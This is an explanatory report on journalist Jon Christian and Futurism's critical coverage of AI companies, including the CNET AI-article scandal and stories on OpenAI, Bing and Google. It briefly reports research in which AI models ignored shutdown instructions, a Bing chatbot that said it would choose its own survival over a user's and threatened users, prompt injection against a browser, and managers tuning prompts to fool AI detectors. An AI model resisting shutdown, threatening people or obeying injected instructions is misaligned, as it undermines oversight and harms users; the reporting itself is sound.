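# Jon Christian and Futurism's skeptical coverage of AI companies

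## Jon Christian's role and Futurism's approach to AI

Jon Christian is a journalist and the executive editor of Futurism, a science and technology news site in New York. Futurism also covers space, energy, medicine and transport, but it has become known for its critical coverage of AI companies and especially of generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or other content from patterns learned from large amounts of data. Christian assigns and edits much of this work. He sometimes reports stories himself, most prominently on the AI-written articles that the technology site CNET published in 2022 and 2023. But his colleagues have the bylines on most of the AI stories, and many of those stories retell news first reported elsewhere, so crediting him with particular parts of the coverage requires some care.

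### Christian's career and job

Christian writes in his Futurism profile that he grew up in southern Vermont, attended Vanderbilt University and worked stints in farming and food service. Before Futurism, he contributed to outlets including the Boston Globe, Vice, Wired, Slate, the Atlantic, Ars Technica and the Outline.

One of his pieces from that period dealt with text that readers mistake for independent journalism, a problem close to his later work on AI. *How brands secretly buy their way into Forbes, Fast Company, and HuffPost*, published by The Outline in December 2017, opens with a marketer offering to pay John Biggs, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, for articles about his clients. Biggs received such offers regularly. Christian interviewed more than two dozen marketers, journalists and others who knew the trade. He describes publicists who quietly paid writers to promote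 clients in articles that never mentioned the money, a passage the technology blog Pixel Envy highlighted in *Contributors to Popular Websites Have Taken Payments for Inserting Brands Into Stories*. Four contributing writers to publications including Mashable and Business Insider spoke to him about their own part in the practice.

Christian showed the same habit of reading other publishers' pages closely in a much more minor story from 2021. The New York Times had accidentally published an article about watermelons on Mars while testing its publishing system. Christian's article about it for Futurism went viral, according to The Daily Beast's *Futurism Bought by VC-Backed Firm Recurrent Ventures*.

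The Daily Beast identified him as managing editor that summer; he later became executive editor. He describes the job as editing, assigning and scouting, with occasional writing. He seems to use "scouting" to mean looking for stories, since he mentions keeping an eye on a wide range of "narratives and issues". He spends much of his day on reporting and commentary published under colleagues' bylines, and tries to find time for his own reporting. He lists the New York Times, the Washington Post, the New Yorker and the Columbia Journalism Review among the publications that have cited stories he broke.

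He also writes that over the past few years he has become more and more interested in how AI shapes the future of media, the web and "information itself". That interest is narrower than AI as a whole and concerns what happens to published information once software can write it cheaply. An editor with long experience in online publishing can investigate that without inside access to an AI laboratory.

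### From Singularity University to Recurrent Ventures

Alex Klokus and Jordan Lejuwaan founded Futurism in 2017 with a grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism projects. Recurrent (2021), in the press release on its purchase of the site, put the founding in 2014, apparently counting from the Reddit science page that Futurism grew out of. Besides publishing news, the young company developed the Gravity Blanket, a popular weighted blanket, and later spun that business off. After that, its largest source of revenue was a studio of about a dozen people who made promotional content for advertisers such as Nokia, as Digiday reported in *Gravity blanket seller Futurism acquired by Singularity University*.

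Singularity University, a company that sells training, events and memberships, mostly to businesses, bought Futurism in March 2019. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008, with program funding from Google, Deloitte and UNICEF among others. Its stated purpose is to teach leaders to solve humanity's "grand challenges" with "exponential technologies", its term for fast-accelerating fields such as AI, robotics and digital biology. Announcing the purchase, Singularity University (2019) said Futurism had "a similar mission and worldview". Digiday reported that Futurism would make and distribute branded content for its new owner's corporate clients, and might eventually become a publishing platform for experts from the Singularity network, on subjects including AI. Rob Nail, Singularity University's chief executive, raised the possibility of full opinion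 pieces by Singularity writers.

Futurism's managers were just as warm about the sale. In their *Special Announcement*, the content director Foster Kamer, the publisher James Del and two others told readers that the future was about to get brighter. They promised that the journalism would not change, that the owner would not interfere and that they would disclose even the appearance of a conflict. They also warned that more people from Singularity University might appear in the stories, and compared the arrangement to Harvard Business School's relationship with the Harvard Business Review.

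In 2019, Futurism would have seemed an unlikely source of some of the sharper criticism of AI companies in the online press. It belonged to an organization whose business depended on confidence in these technologies, and Futurism's own leaders called the match "a perfect merging of interests".

Futurism's critical AI coverage came after Recurrent Ventures acquired the site in July 2021, but the timing alone doesn't show that the sale caused it. Recurrent was a venture-backed company that had already bought 18 media brands. Christian told The Daily Beast that the site would now "loosen the collar" and be "a little less risk-averse in terms of voice", which is the closest thing to a stated plan for the change in tone. But he was talking about voice, new audiences and a broader editorial perspective, and mentioned neither AI nor the former owner. Del gave a commercial reason for the sale, saying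 that Singularity University's business model had changed. Kamer and Del, who signed the glowing announcement of 2019, appear alongside Christian as leaders of the brand in Recurrent's press release two years later. AI itself also became a different subject after the sale, when ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public in November 2022.

Recurrent still owns Futurism. In May 2026 the company announced a sale of four other titles to the publisher Ziff Davis (Recurrent, *Ziff Davis Acquires Business of Home, Domino, Dwell, and Popular Science*, 2026). Recurrent's *What we do* page still lists Futurism as its science and technology title and describes it in terms as upbeat as anything from 2019, mentioning an "engaging and inclusive approach" to innovation and "the brightest thinkers".

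### What the site promises its readers

In Futurism's *About Us*, the staff offer readers a "smart sensibility and gimlet-eyed perspective" (sharp and watchful). They describe the vast majority of the site as news, with some features, interviews and occasional opinion pieces. The site covers the "titans of industry" and technologies that affect everybody's life, but not consumer gadgets.

Futurism's *Editorial Standards* define its "core news product" more loosely, to include original reporting, "news contextualizing", perspective pieces, "sensibility stories" and opinion. Attitude is therefore part of the news writing, and a writer may report an executive's remark and ridicule it in the same sentence. Unlike a writer who neutrally repeats a press release, a Futurism writer can immediately point out that a promise seems to claim more for a technology than the evidence supports, but readers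 then have to separate the facts from the writer's judgment.

Neither document commits the site to skepticism about AI. The mission statement in the standards mentions breakthroughs and "awe-inducing narratives", and lists AI as one of several fields, alongside renewable energy and quantum computing. The site's current menu gives a better idea of its priorities. It lists AI first, with separate categories for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

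Futurism's standards make on-record interviews the rule for original reporting. Writers may use background or off-record sources only when they have to, and must then explain why the source needs discretion. Futurism also promises to verify the claims in its own reporting and in the reporting it cites from elsewhere. If the staff cannot verify a claim but still think it material, they qualify it. Verifying other outlets' reporting is demanding for a small newsroom that publishes many short items, because checking another outlet's anonymous source is often impossible. In practice, much will depend on how visibly the writer qualifies the claim. When a story contains an error, the editors promise to add a correction at the top explaining what was wrong, how it happened and what they changed.

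The standards also bar owners, investors and advertising staff from any authority over what the site publishes, and require labels on sponsored content. The site has made such promises under two owners. They are Futurism's own description of how it operates, and no outside body enforces them.

Futurism makes its money from advertising, plus some commission on products that a separate, non-news team writes about. During the pandemic, James Del wrote in *Dear Futurism Readers* that the ten-person operation had put up a paywall at $5.99 a month because it could not "rely on advertisers alone to make ends meet". The site became free again in October 2021, three months after Recurrent bought it. A publisher that depends on advertising needs traffic, and strong headlines bring it. Enthusiastic technology sites face the same pressure, so it hardly explains why Futurism's headlines lean against AI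 companies, though it may help explain why they are so strong.

### How far the stance is Christian's

The standards describe the editorial team as "led by content director Foster Kamer". The masthead in *About Us* also lists Kamer at the top, under "leadership". Christian comes first in the editorial list below, followed by senior editor Victor Tangermann, staff writers Noor Al-Sibai and Maggie Harrison, and contributors Frank Landymore and Sharon Adarlo.

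That masthead is out of date. It names Recurrent as the owner, so it was written or revised after July 2021. But it divides the site into a main section, a column of short news items (The Byte) and a medical blog (Neoscope), while the site now has sections for AI, society, health, machines, science, space and transport. Harrison now uses the byline Maggie Harrison Dupré, and Joe Wilkins, who wrote AI stories for the site in September and October 2026, is not listed. The page is good evidence of the chain of command in the years after the sale, but weak evidence of who holds each post today, including Kamer's.

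Christian still influences the coverage. Scouting and assigning stories gives him a large say in which companies the small site pursues, and he writes that he works with colleagues on both commentary and reporting. But the rules don't require every story to go through him. Each piece must either get at least one edit or go out under a designated editor, and other people edit too. Tangermann, who has been at the site since 2017, writes in his Futurism profile that his role increasingly includes editing.

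Futurism's writers bring views of their own. Wilkins, whose earlier work appeared in the socialist magazine Jacobin and with the left-wing publisher Verso, says in his Futurism profile that he covers "the intersection of technology and power". Landymore's interests include the "esoteric ideologies of Silicon Valley executives", and he says in his Futurism profile that he broke the CNET story often linked with Christian. Futurism's archive page *More from Maggie Harrison Dupré* lists many AI stories under her byline and one under a joint byline with Christian.

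The skeptical stance is probably best described as Futurism's, with Christian as one of the two or three people who have done most to set it. The writer of each story is primarily responsible for its facts and judgments. Christian is directly responsible for the stories under his own name and shares responsibility for the rest as an editor, though the public record rarely shows how large his share was.

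### Original investigations and aggregated stories

The standards distinguish between Futurism's own reporting and reporting it cites, which affects how far a story can be relied on. An original investigation, such as Harrison's 2023 article on AI-generated writers at Sports Illustrated, rests on evidence the outlet gathered itself, such as leaked messages, interviews or its own comparison of texts. The magazine removed author profiles and articles from its website after the reporting. On Point, a public radio show, invited Harrison to be a guest on its episode *What happened to Sports Illustrated?* (2023) because she had reported the story.

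An aggregated story is a short news item based mainly on another outlet's reporting, a social media post, a study or a public statement. These items take two or three minutes to read and vary a good deal in reliability. *Publisher of Axios Boasts That He Uses AI to "Read" Everything* (Landymore, 2026) covers an article in which Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of the news site Axios, praised AI as a reading aid. Frank Landymore adds scorn to a fact that is easy to check, because Johnston published the article under his own name.

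In *Investor Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Point At Which Economic Systems Collapse*, Joe Wilkins (2026) wrote about the investor Raoul Pal, who had begun to warn that AI would cause an economic upheaval. The summary under the headline calls the predicted cataclysm "vague". The story is evidence only that Pal made the prediction, not that it is correct. The same caution applies whenever an aggregated story repeats a claim about what an AI system can do or will be able to do, because reporting a claim does not test it.

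Allegations against a company need the most care. In September 2026, Wilkins's *Anthropic Is Building a Huge Surveillance System to Spy on Anti-AI Activists* relayed a report about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The headline presents the allegation as fact, but the summary includes the word "reportedly". Readers who want to know whether the allegation is true have to check what documents or witnesses support it in the original report, because sites that retell the report without doing their own reporting add no new evidence.

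Some stories mix original and secondhand reporting. A writer who starts from someone else's scoop may call the company or find a new document, and so add some original reporting to a mostly secondhand story. Checking who established the story's central fact is more useful than trying to classify the whole story.

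## Investigations of AI-written articles at CNET and other publishers

Futurism's best-known original investigation was about CNET, which the marketing company Red Ventures owned from 2020 to 2024. Red Ventures also owned the finance sites Bankrate and CreditCards.com. In November 2022, CNET's personal finance team began publishing short explainers drafted with generative AI, under headlines such as "What Is Zelle and How Does It Work?" Frank Landymore broke the story for Futurism in January 2023. Christian then reported factual errors and copied passages in the articles, and he and Maggie Harrison Dupré later obtained material leaked from inside Red Ventures.

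### The "CNET Money Staff" byline

CNET ran the explainers under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Roush (2023), in *CNET is using AI to write stories*, quotes Landymore's observation that readers had to click on the byline to find a note about "automation technology". Landymore relied on this public note, which a few readers had already noticed, and CNET never disputed the central fact. Plagiarism Today's *CNET's AI Plagiarism Debacle* credits him with this first story and Christian with the next one, on errors.

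It is less clear whether CNET hid the practice. It had a standing disclosure, as TheWrap noted in *CNET Removes the Word 'Staff' From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories*, but readers had to click on the byline to see it, and few do. A CNET employee told Futurism that they hadn't known about the AI articles before Landymore's story. Sato reported in *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* that Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, later told her staff, "We didn't do it in secret. We did it quietly." CNET soon dropped "Staff" from the bylines and later moved the disclosure to where readers could see it without clicking.

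### Errors in the compound-interest article

On January 16, Guglielmo defended the program in a post, promising readers that an editor with expertise in the topic had reviewed and fact-checked every article. She highlighted several articles, including an explainer on compound interest. Christian read the explainer closely and published his findings in *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023).

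The explainer included the formula for compound interest, in which a deposit P at a yearly rate r, compounded n times a year for t years, grows to P(1 + r/n)^(nt). With $10,000 at 3%, compounded once a year, the balance after one year is $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300. CNET told readers that the saver would "earn" $10,300, but the saver earns only $300, since the other $10,000 is the original deposit. In the second year the interest is 3% of $10,300, or $309, and the extra $9 comes from compounding. CNET calculated the balance correctly but described it as earnings, so a beginner who took the sentence literally would expect to more than double their money in a year.

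In the second error, CNET told readers they would pay a flat $1,000 in interest each year on a $25,000 car loan at 4%. Borrowers normally pay interest only on what they still owe, so the interest shrinks as they repay. On a five-year loan with equal monthly payments, the interest comes to about $916 in the first year and about $2,625 in total, while CNET's description implies $5,000. CNET also claimed that a one-year certificate of deposit, a savings product with a fixed term, compounds only once. Christian found one from Chase that compounds daily and one from Capital One that compounds monthly.

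Christian also asked Michael Dowling, a finance professor in Dublin, about the first two errors, and Dowling agreed that CNET was wrong. Any reader can repeat these checks, so readers don't have to trust Futurism. CNET corrected all three errors, and a fourth that Christian had missed, in a long note that Vice reprinted in *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction*.

Christian showed that CNET had published false statements in an article that its editor-in-chief had held up as an example. He attributed the mistakes to the AI, but he hadn't seen the drafts. CNET's editors wrote the outlines and then expanded and edited what the tool produced, so a person may have written or altered any of the false statements. Christian suggested that editors who approve a stream of fluent machine text lose concentration, as safety drivers in self-driving cars do. That is plausible,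 but he had no direct evidence of how CNET's editors worked. CNET also pointed to the editing in its statement, saying that "humans make mistakes, too".

### Copied passages

On a staff call on January 20, CNET's managers announced a pause in AI articles, and executives said that Bankrate and CreditCards.com would stop too. A few days later Christian published *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023), in which he set sentences from the AI articles beside earlier ones from Forbes Advisor, Investopedia, The Balance and Bankrate.

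Some of the pairs are weak evidence of copying. CNET's headline "Can You Buy a Gift Card With a Credit Card?" differs from a Forbes headline only in using the singular, but it is the obvious way to ask the question. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for a CNET sentence that began "Becoming an authorized user can help you avoid applying for a card". Bankrate had earlier published a sentence beginning "Becoming an authorized user also lets you avoid having to apply for a card", and the two sentences end almost identically. Christian found similar pairs throughout an article on overdraft fees, and wrote that in some articles virtually every sentence seemed to have a published counterpart.

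Christian showed examples to Jeff Schatten, a professor at Washington and Lee University who studies AI-enabled misconduct. Schatten said they "clearly" amounted to plagiarism and that a student who did this repeatedly would almost certainly face expulsion. Antony Aumann, a philosopher at Northern Michigan University, also called it plagiarism, which he defines as presenting something as your own when it isn't. Both men judged passages that Christian had chosen, so they could not say how common such passages were.

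Comparing finished texts also can't show how the copying happened. Christian inferred that the tool took sentences from existing articles and reworded them. This fits Sato's report that Lance Davis, the Red Ventures vice president of content, said on the staff call that editors could choose the web domains, and even sections of them, from which the tool would draw its data. A tool that works from a few competitors' pages could easily produce close paraphrases of them. But another executive, Lindsey Turrentine, declined to answer questions on the call about training data and plagiarism, and Red Ventures never published a full description of the system.

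Engadget, in *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, objected to the word "plagiarism" because software doesn't know it is breaking an ethical rule, and blamed the editors who should have checked for originality. The objection is reasonable for the software, but on Aumann's definition CNET itself committed plagiarism because it presented the sentences as its own.

### CNET's audit and its defense

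Guglielmo gave a fuller account on January 25 (CNET, 2023). She described a test of 77 short articles, about 1% of what the site published in that period. The finance team had audited all of them after someone "rightly" cited one for errors. In "a handful" of cases, she wrote, an editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed a close match. She said CNET would restart the tool once it was confident its process would catch human and AI errors.

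As Thorbecke pointed out in *Plagued with errors*, Guglielmo didn't say how many articles needed correcting. The Verge reported in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* that 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%, had corrections. By CNET's account, only a small number needed substantial correction, while others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. The count shows that the promised review often failed, but not how much worse the AI articles were than CNET's usual work, because no one seems to have audited the site's human-written finance explainers in the same way.

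The Desk's *CNET editor unapologetic over use of error-prone robot* (2023) challenged Guglielmo's account of a small test that started in November, citing reports that Red Ventures had used such software for well over a year. Part of the conflict comes from confusing two tools. A former employee had told The Verge that CNET had long used Wordsmith, nicknamed "Mortgotron", for its daily stories on mortgage rates. Guglielmo complained that some writers had conflated this with the new tool. Her complaint was reasonable, because putting new numbers into a template is much simpler than composing an explainer. But her figures covered only CNET, and an employee told The Verge that other Red Ventures sites had already published AI articles by the time CNET's staff heard of the plan.

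### Bankrate's mortgage article

Bankrate paused its AI articles only briefly. Christian kept checking the site's AI byline and found two new articles within days, then a third, which he wrote about in *CNET Sister Site Restarts AI Articles, Immediately Publishes Idiotic Error*. The third article was about the 5/1 adjustable-rate mortgage, which has a fixed rate for five years and a rate that changes every year after that. Bankrate called it "a 30-year mortgage", and Christian objected that lenders also offer it with shorter terms.

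This is a much smaller mistake than those at CNET, and the headline exaggerates it. Christian wrote that the previous version of the article had been correct before the AI reworded it, but that version also described the loan as a type of 30-year mortgage. His complaint about what Bankrate left out is more serious. The article listed lower payments and "more house" among the advantages, but never explicitly addressed the risk of paying more over the life of the loan. Christian overstated that risk when he wrote that borrowers will end up paying "vastly more". The amount depends on where interest rates go and how long they keep the loan.

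The earliest copy of the article saved by the Internet Archive had a human journalist's byline. At some point in 2022, Bankrate replaced that byline with the AI one, apparently without changing the text. The Verge had found the same change in another Bankrate article. After Christian sent questions, Red Ventures took down the new version and the two other recent articles but didn't reply.

### What Red Ventures managers knew and wanted

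Reporters couldn't learn what managers intended from published pages alone, so they needed people or documents from inside the company. The most damaging account was The Verge's *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say*, published in February 2023. Red Ventures had discussed the results of its tests of the AI tool at a meeting in October 2022, a month before CNET began using it. The tool wrote faster than people, but its drafts took much longer to edit, and it produced plausible falsehoods and copied language from its sources. "They were well aware of the fact that the AI plagiarized and hallucinated," someone who attended the meeting told The Verge.

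The only attendee The Verge quoted about the meeting was unnamed, and Red Ventures ignored the publication's questions. A CNET spokesperson later denied the claims about pressure to favor advertisers, but didn't mention the October meeting. If the account is accurate, managers knew the tool was unreliable before they used it. That doesn't prove they knowingly published false articles, because they may have believed editors would catch the mistakes. But they would also have known how much editing the drafts needed, which makes the weak review harder to excuse.

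Christian's *Leaked Messages Show How CNET's Parent Company Really Sees AI-Generated Content* described internal messages from Slack, a workplace chat program. Much of the income of Red Ventures, CNET's parent company, depended on Google. The company published answers to questions that people type into the search engine, and earned a fee when a reader followed a link and signed up for a credit card or loan. Jake Gronsky, its director of search engine optimization (getting pages to rank highly), worried that the scandal had made Google issue a public statement. He feared that Google would treat the company's sites more harshly and wrote, "Disclosing AI content is like telling the IRS you have a cash-only business."

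Kevin Hughes, who ran AI content for the company's education sites, expected Google to recognize machine-written text. He discussed adding data to the prompts so that a detector "might get confused". A third manager, Tim Merithew, said senior leaders wanted people to say "AI" less and preferred the word "tooling".

Google allowed AI text. Its search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said that Google considered how useful a page was when ranking it, regardless of how it was made, but would treat content written to game the rankings as spam. Gronsky and Hughes therefore had reason to worry even if their pages were entirely accurate.

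A few messages may show only what their senders thought, rather than what the company decided. A recording from the end of February strengthens the case, at least regarding Google. For *CNET's Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré obtained audio of a meeting at which managers described a second rollout. Cameron Hurta, the managing editor for AI-powered content, said that new "AI likeness scores" would help ensure that articles read as human and would not "get tagged as being AI content". He also promised a better plagiarism checker and links to sources. Davis announced an expert review board and said he would read every article himself before publication. The Verge confirmed that the meeting took place.

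The evidence is weaker for Christian's charge that employees were scheming to also hide AI content from readers. CNET made its disclosures more prominent during the same weeks. The education sites had no AI labels, but his source for how much of their content came from AI was a former employee who relied partly on suspicion. Hughes's boasts give that suspicion some support. On LinkedIn he described using AI on a dozen of the company's sites, and on Slack he claimed that he and a colleague had produced 90 pages of short entries in about a day.

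### The consequences for CNET

In June 2023, CNET adopted a policy against stories written entirely by AI, according to The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023). By then, Wikipedia's editors had spent months discussing whether to keep citing CNET, and they lowered its rating on their list of frequently used sources. Accounts of the new rating differ. Thubron, in *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*, wrote that the list classed CNET as "generally unreliable" from November 2022 to the present. Ars Technica, in *AI-generated articles prompt Wikipedia to downgrade CNET's reliability rating*, reported that this label covered only November 2022 to January 2023, when CNET was publishing the AI articles, and that the rating was "no consensus" for the time since Red Ventures bought the site.

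The downgrade shows that the scandal hurt CNET's reputation, but it isn't independent evidence of errors, because the editors relied largely on press reports. The editors also blamed a wider decline in standards under Red Ventures. CNET replied that it stood by its work, was not actively using AI to create new content and had no specific plans to restart.

Red Ventures agreed in August 2024 to sell CNET to Ziff Davis for $100 million, a fifth of what it had paid for the site. Higher interest rates and a weaker advertising market also reduced CNET's value, so the sale price is a poor measure of the harm done by the 77 AI-written articles.

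### The A.V. Club, Sports Illustrated and AdVon

In 2023, Landymore and Christian again used side-by-side comparison, this time on AI-generated film lists at The A.V. Club, an entertainment site that G/O Media then owned. They found descriptions that matched those on the film database IMDb almost word for word. The A.V. Club's notice was clearer than CNET's, as it told readers that an AI engine compiled the text from IMDb data. But readers were unlikely to realize from this that whole sentences came from IMDb.

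Harrison Dupré's investigation of Sports Illustrated that November first looked at the writers. She found the portrait of one of them, "Drew Ortiz", for sale on a website of AI-generated headshots, and could find no sign that he existed. This was strong evidence that the author was fake, but a person could still have written the articles under his name. For the claim that AI had also produced some of the text, she relied on anonymous sources involved in making the content.

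Sports Illustrated blamed an outside supplier, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that humans wrote and edited the articles, according to PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*. The magazine said that AdVon's writers had used pen names, which it did not condone, and that it had ended the partnership. The magazine's union said it was horrified and demanded to know what else had been published under the Sports Illustrated name.

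In 2024 Harrison Dupré followed up with a long investigation of AdVon, based on interviews with people who had worked there and on internal material, including a training video that showed an AI tool generating product reviews. These sources were better evidence of AdVon's methods than the published pages. AdVon replied that it used AI alongside human writers for clients who wanted it, and that Sports Illustrated was not one of them. The video shows that AdVon had such a tool, but doesn't establish who wrote any particular article for the magazine.

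### Revenue, bylines and jobs

These publishers all used cheap text to fill pages that could earn money from search traffic or shopping links. Hughes boasted that AI could write 750 words for less than a penny. The Verge cited estimates that each credit card sign-up was worth about $250, and a New York Times figure of up to $900. At $250, one sign-up would pay for generating at least 25,000 such articles. Careful editing costs far more than generating the text, and Red Ventures' own tests had found that AI drafts needed more editing. The savings therefore depended heavily on editors spending little time on each article, which may explain the errors better than any one editor's carelessness.

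CNET published AI-written articles under a byline that suggested a human staff, Bankrate put the AI's byline on a person's work, and Sports Illustrated credited articles to people who didn't exist. The resulting confusion hurt real writers. Sarah Szczypinski had left CNET's finance team months before the AI articles began, but people still asked whether she had used AI, and she had CNET remove her name from dozens of articles.

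The effect on jobs is harder to establish. After Landymore's first story, the screenwriter Brenden Gallagher wrote that writing articles like CNET's had supported him in his twenties. Hughes expected writers of routine copy to retrain as copy editors. Sato reported in *CNET is doing big layoffs* that Red Ventures laid off around a dozen people at CNET in March 2023, about 10% of the public masthead, and moved Guglielmo to a job in AI strategy. In *CNET Hits Staff With Layoffs After Disastrous Pivot to AI Journalism*, Christian and Noor Al-Sibai acknowledged that the link between the AI articles and the layoffs was unclear, but ended by calling AI "a great excuse to lay off workers". CNET had gone through several rounds of layoffs before the scandal, and one former employee told The Verge that everyone there feared Red Ventures more than AI.

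More recent cases suggest that human reviewers still miss AI errors, even in newsrooms that know the risks. In February 2026 Ars Technica, which had covered CNET's troubles, retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), Ars Technica called this a serious failure and said its written policy already reflected the risks of relying on such tools. The newspaper chain McClatchy, a former client of AdVon, now uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. Columbia Journalism Review reported that one of these versions, in the Sacramento Bee, mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused a congressman of sexual misconduct. The original reporters had reviewed the AI version before publication, as company policy required, but missed the mistake.

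## Reporting and commentary on AI firms, their products and their executives

Christian edits the newsroom that produces Futurism's coverage of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but no story about these companies turned up under his own byline. Victor Tangermann, Frank Landymore, Joe Wilkins and Maggie Harrison Dupré wrote most of the coverage. They usually started from other people's findings or statements rather than from leaked messages like those behind the CNET stories.

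### Sixteen stories about OpenAI

In late October 2025, Futurism's OpenAI page listed 16 stories. Tangermann wrote six of them, Landymore five, Wilkins three and Harrison Dupré two. The table sorts the stories by their main evidence, based on their headlines and one-line summaries.

| Main evidence | Stories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by experts, insiders or a politician | 6 | Senator Bernie Sanders called on the government to break up OpenAI to protect jobs |
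| Public events and decisions | 4 | OpenAI became a for-profit public benefit corporation |
| Research | 2 | Several leading AI models ignored instructions to shut down |
| Another outlet's report | 2 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly recruited a Caltech engineer for a brain-reading startup |
| A lawsuit | 1 | A family alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions on discussing suicide |
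| A verdict on a product | 1 | Tangermann called OpenAI's new web browser, Atlas, "a bit of a mess" |

The summaries contain no mention of documents or interviews that Futurism obtained, although the full articles may include some. Three of Tangermann's six stories were about Atlas, which OpenAI had just released. Two of those concerned prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page, and the system follows them as if the user had given them. Researchers can demonstrate such an attack and others can repeat it, so these two stories had firmer support than those based on someone's opinion.

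Some of the headlines go well beyond the summaries printed with them. "Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman" sounds like a personal gift, but according to Wilkins's summary, the plutonium was for Altman's nuclear company Oklo, one of four that the government had chosen to test experimental reactor designs. Landymore's headline about AI systems "developing a 'survival drive'" gives only one possible explanation for what the researchers observed, which was models ignoring explicit instructions to shut down. A model might also carry on because its training rewarded finishing the task.

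Tangermann's "What Tech Insiders Actually Think of AI Is Extremely Revealing" suggests that people in the industry privately have a low opinion of the technology. But according to the summary, they thought extreme hype was getting in the way of making the most of it, so they wanted to use AI. Harrison Dupré was more careful in "OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death", whose headline goes no further than the lawsuit.

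Editors at most news sites write or revise many of the headlines, so Christian or another editor may be responsible for some of the exaggeration.

### Bing's threats and Google's prices

In February 2023, Microsoft began a limited preview of a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology for its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that it could turn hostile. Tangermann's article *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* relied on screenshots from Marvin von Hagen, an engineering student who had helped expose the chatbot's confidential instructions. The chatbot called him "a threat to my security and privacy" and, when asked to choose between his survival and its own, answered, "I would probably choose my own."

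The behavior was certainly real. Von Hagen posted a video as well as screenshots, which are easy to fake, and other people were getting similar results. Futurism was one of many outlets that described it. The programmer Simon Willison's dated list of the coverage, *Notes from Bing Chat*, includes articles from Ars Technica on February 14 and the New York Times on February 16. Futurism published Harrison Dupré's "Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist" a day later.

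The meaning of the behavior is less clear. Tangermann's *Bing AI Names Specific Human Enemies, Explains Plans to Punish Them* used a test by Avram Piltch of the technology site Tom's Hardware. Piltch said he had needed no workarounds or prompt injection, but his question, "who has marked you and what do you want to do about it", assumed that the chatbot had enemies. A system that continues a conversation plausibly is likely to answer as if that were true. The "plans" were to sue, or to retaliate if somebody harmed it first. The chatbot named von Hagen and another student, Kevin Liu, then deleted the names, though Piltch had saved them in screenshots.

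Tangermann conceded that these were "empty threats", but added that it doesn't take much to turn a mob on someone online. That is a reasonable worry when a large company's product names private individuals as targets. His headline is less reasonable, because it presents generated text as the intentions of a chatbot that holds a grudge. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica had warned about this in a tweet, calling it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing's chatbot had human feelings. The tweet has since been deleted, but Willison's list preserves it.

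Microsoft told Futurism that the system might make mistakes during the preview and that feedback would help improve the models. Tangermann doubted that the company could fix the problem in time, writing that the "window of opportunity is starting to close". Microsoft kept the chatbot and later renamed it Copilot. Tangermann's first story also asked OpenAI and Microsoft employees to contact the site, anonymously if they wished, which is one way a small newsroom can use an aggregated story to find sources for an original one.

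Tangermann made a more measurable complaint about Google in *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices* (2026), which reported a study's finding that the same products cost 21.6% more on average in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, than in its traditional search. That is a serious difference for shoppers. But "ripping off" suggests that Google was overcharging them, and a comparison of listed prices can't show why the system favored more expensive offers or whether Google gained from it.

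Other outlets have also used strong headlines about Google's AI search. Popular Science's *Study* put the number of wrong answers in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, at "millions" every hour. The article cites more than 4 trillion searches a year, or roughly 460 million an hour. If every search produced a summary, an error rate of just 1% would produce 4.6 million wrong answers an hour. Readers can get a fair idea of Google's scale from such a headline, but little sense of how far to trust any one answer. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, gave a more useful figure from another analysis, in which one claim in nine lacked support in the sources, though some of those claims may still have been true.

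### What later progress did to the product stories

A fault that a journalist finds in a new product may be gone within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluation group METR in November 2026, reports the length of task that models can complete about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Public models now manage up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, most of them in software.

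The Bing stories were good evidence of how one product behaved in February 2023, but they are therefore no guide to what AI can do today. METR's results don't make every old complaint obsolete, because METR measured whether models could finish tasks, not whether a browser will follow instructions hidden in a web page. A model can become much more capable and still have that kind of weakness, which may matter more once people let the model act for them.

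Futurism's skepticism fell behind events in mathematics. On November 3, 2026, the summary of Landymore's *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter* (2026) wrongly referred to "purported math breakthroughs". By then an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in May 2026. In October OpenAI had also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. It published a version of the proof that a computer can check, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

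Landymore had better grounds for doubting Altman's larger claim, that AI is now smarter than the best human scientists. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A skeptic could make the same argument against Altman without questioning the proofs.

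### ChatGPT and delusions

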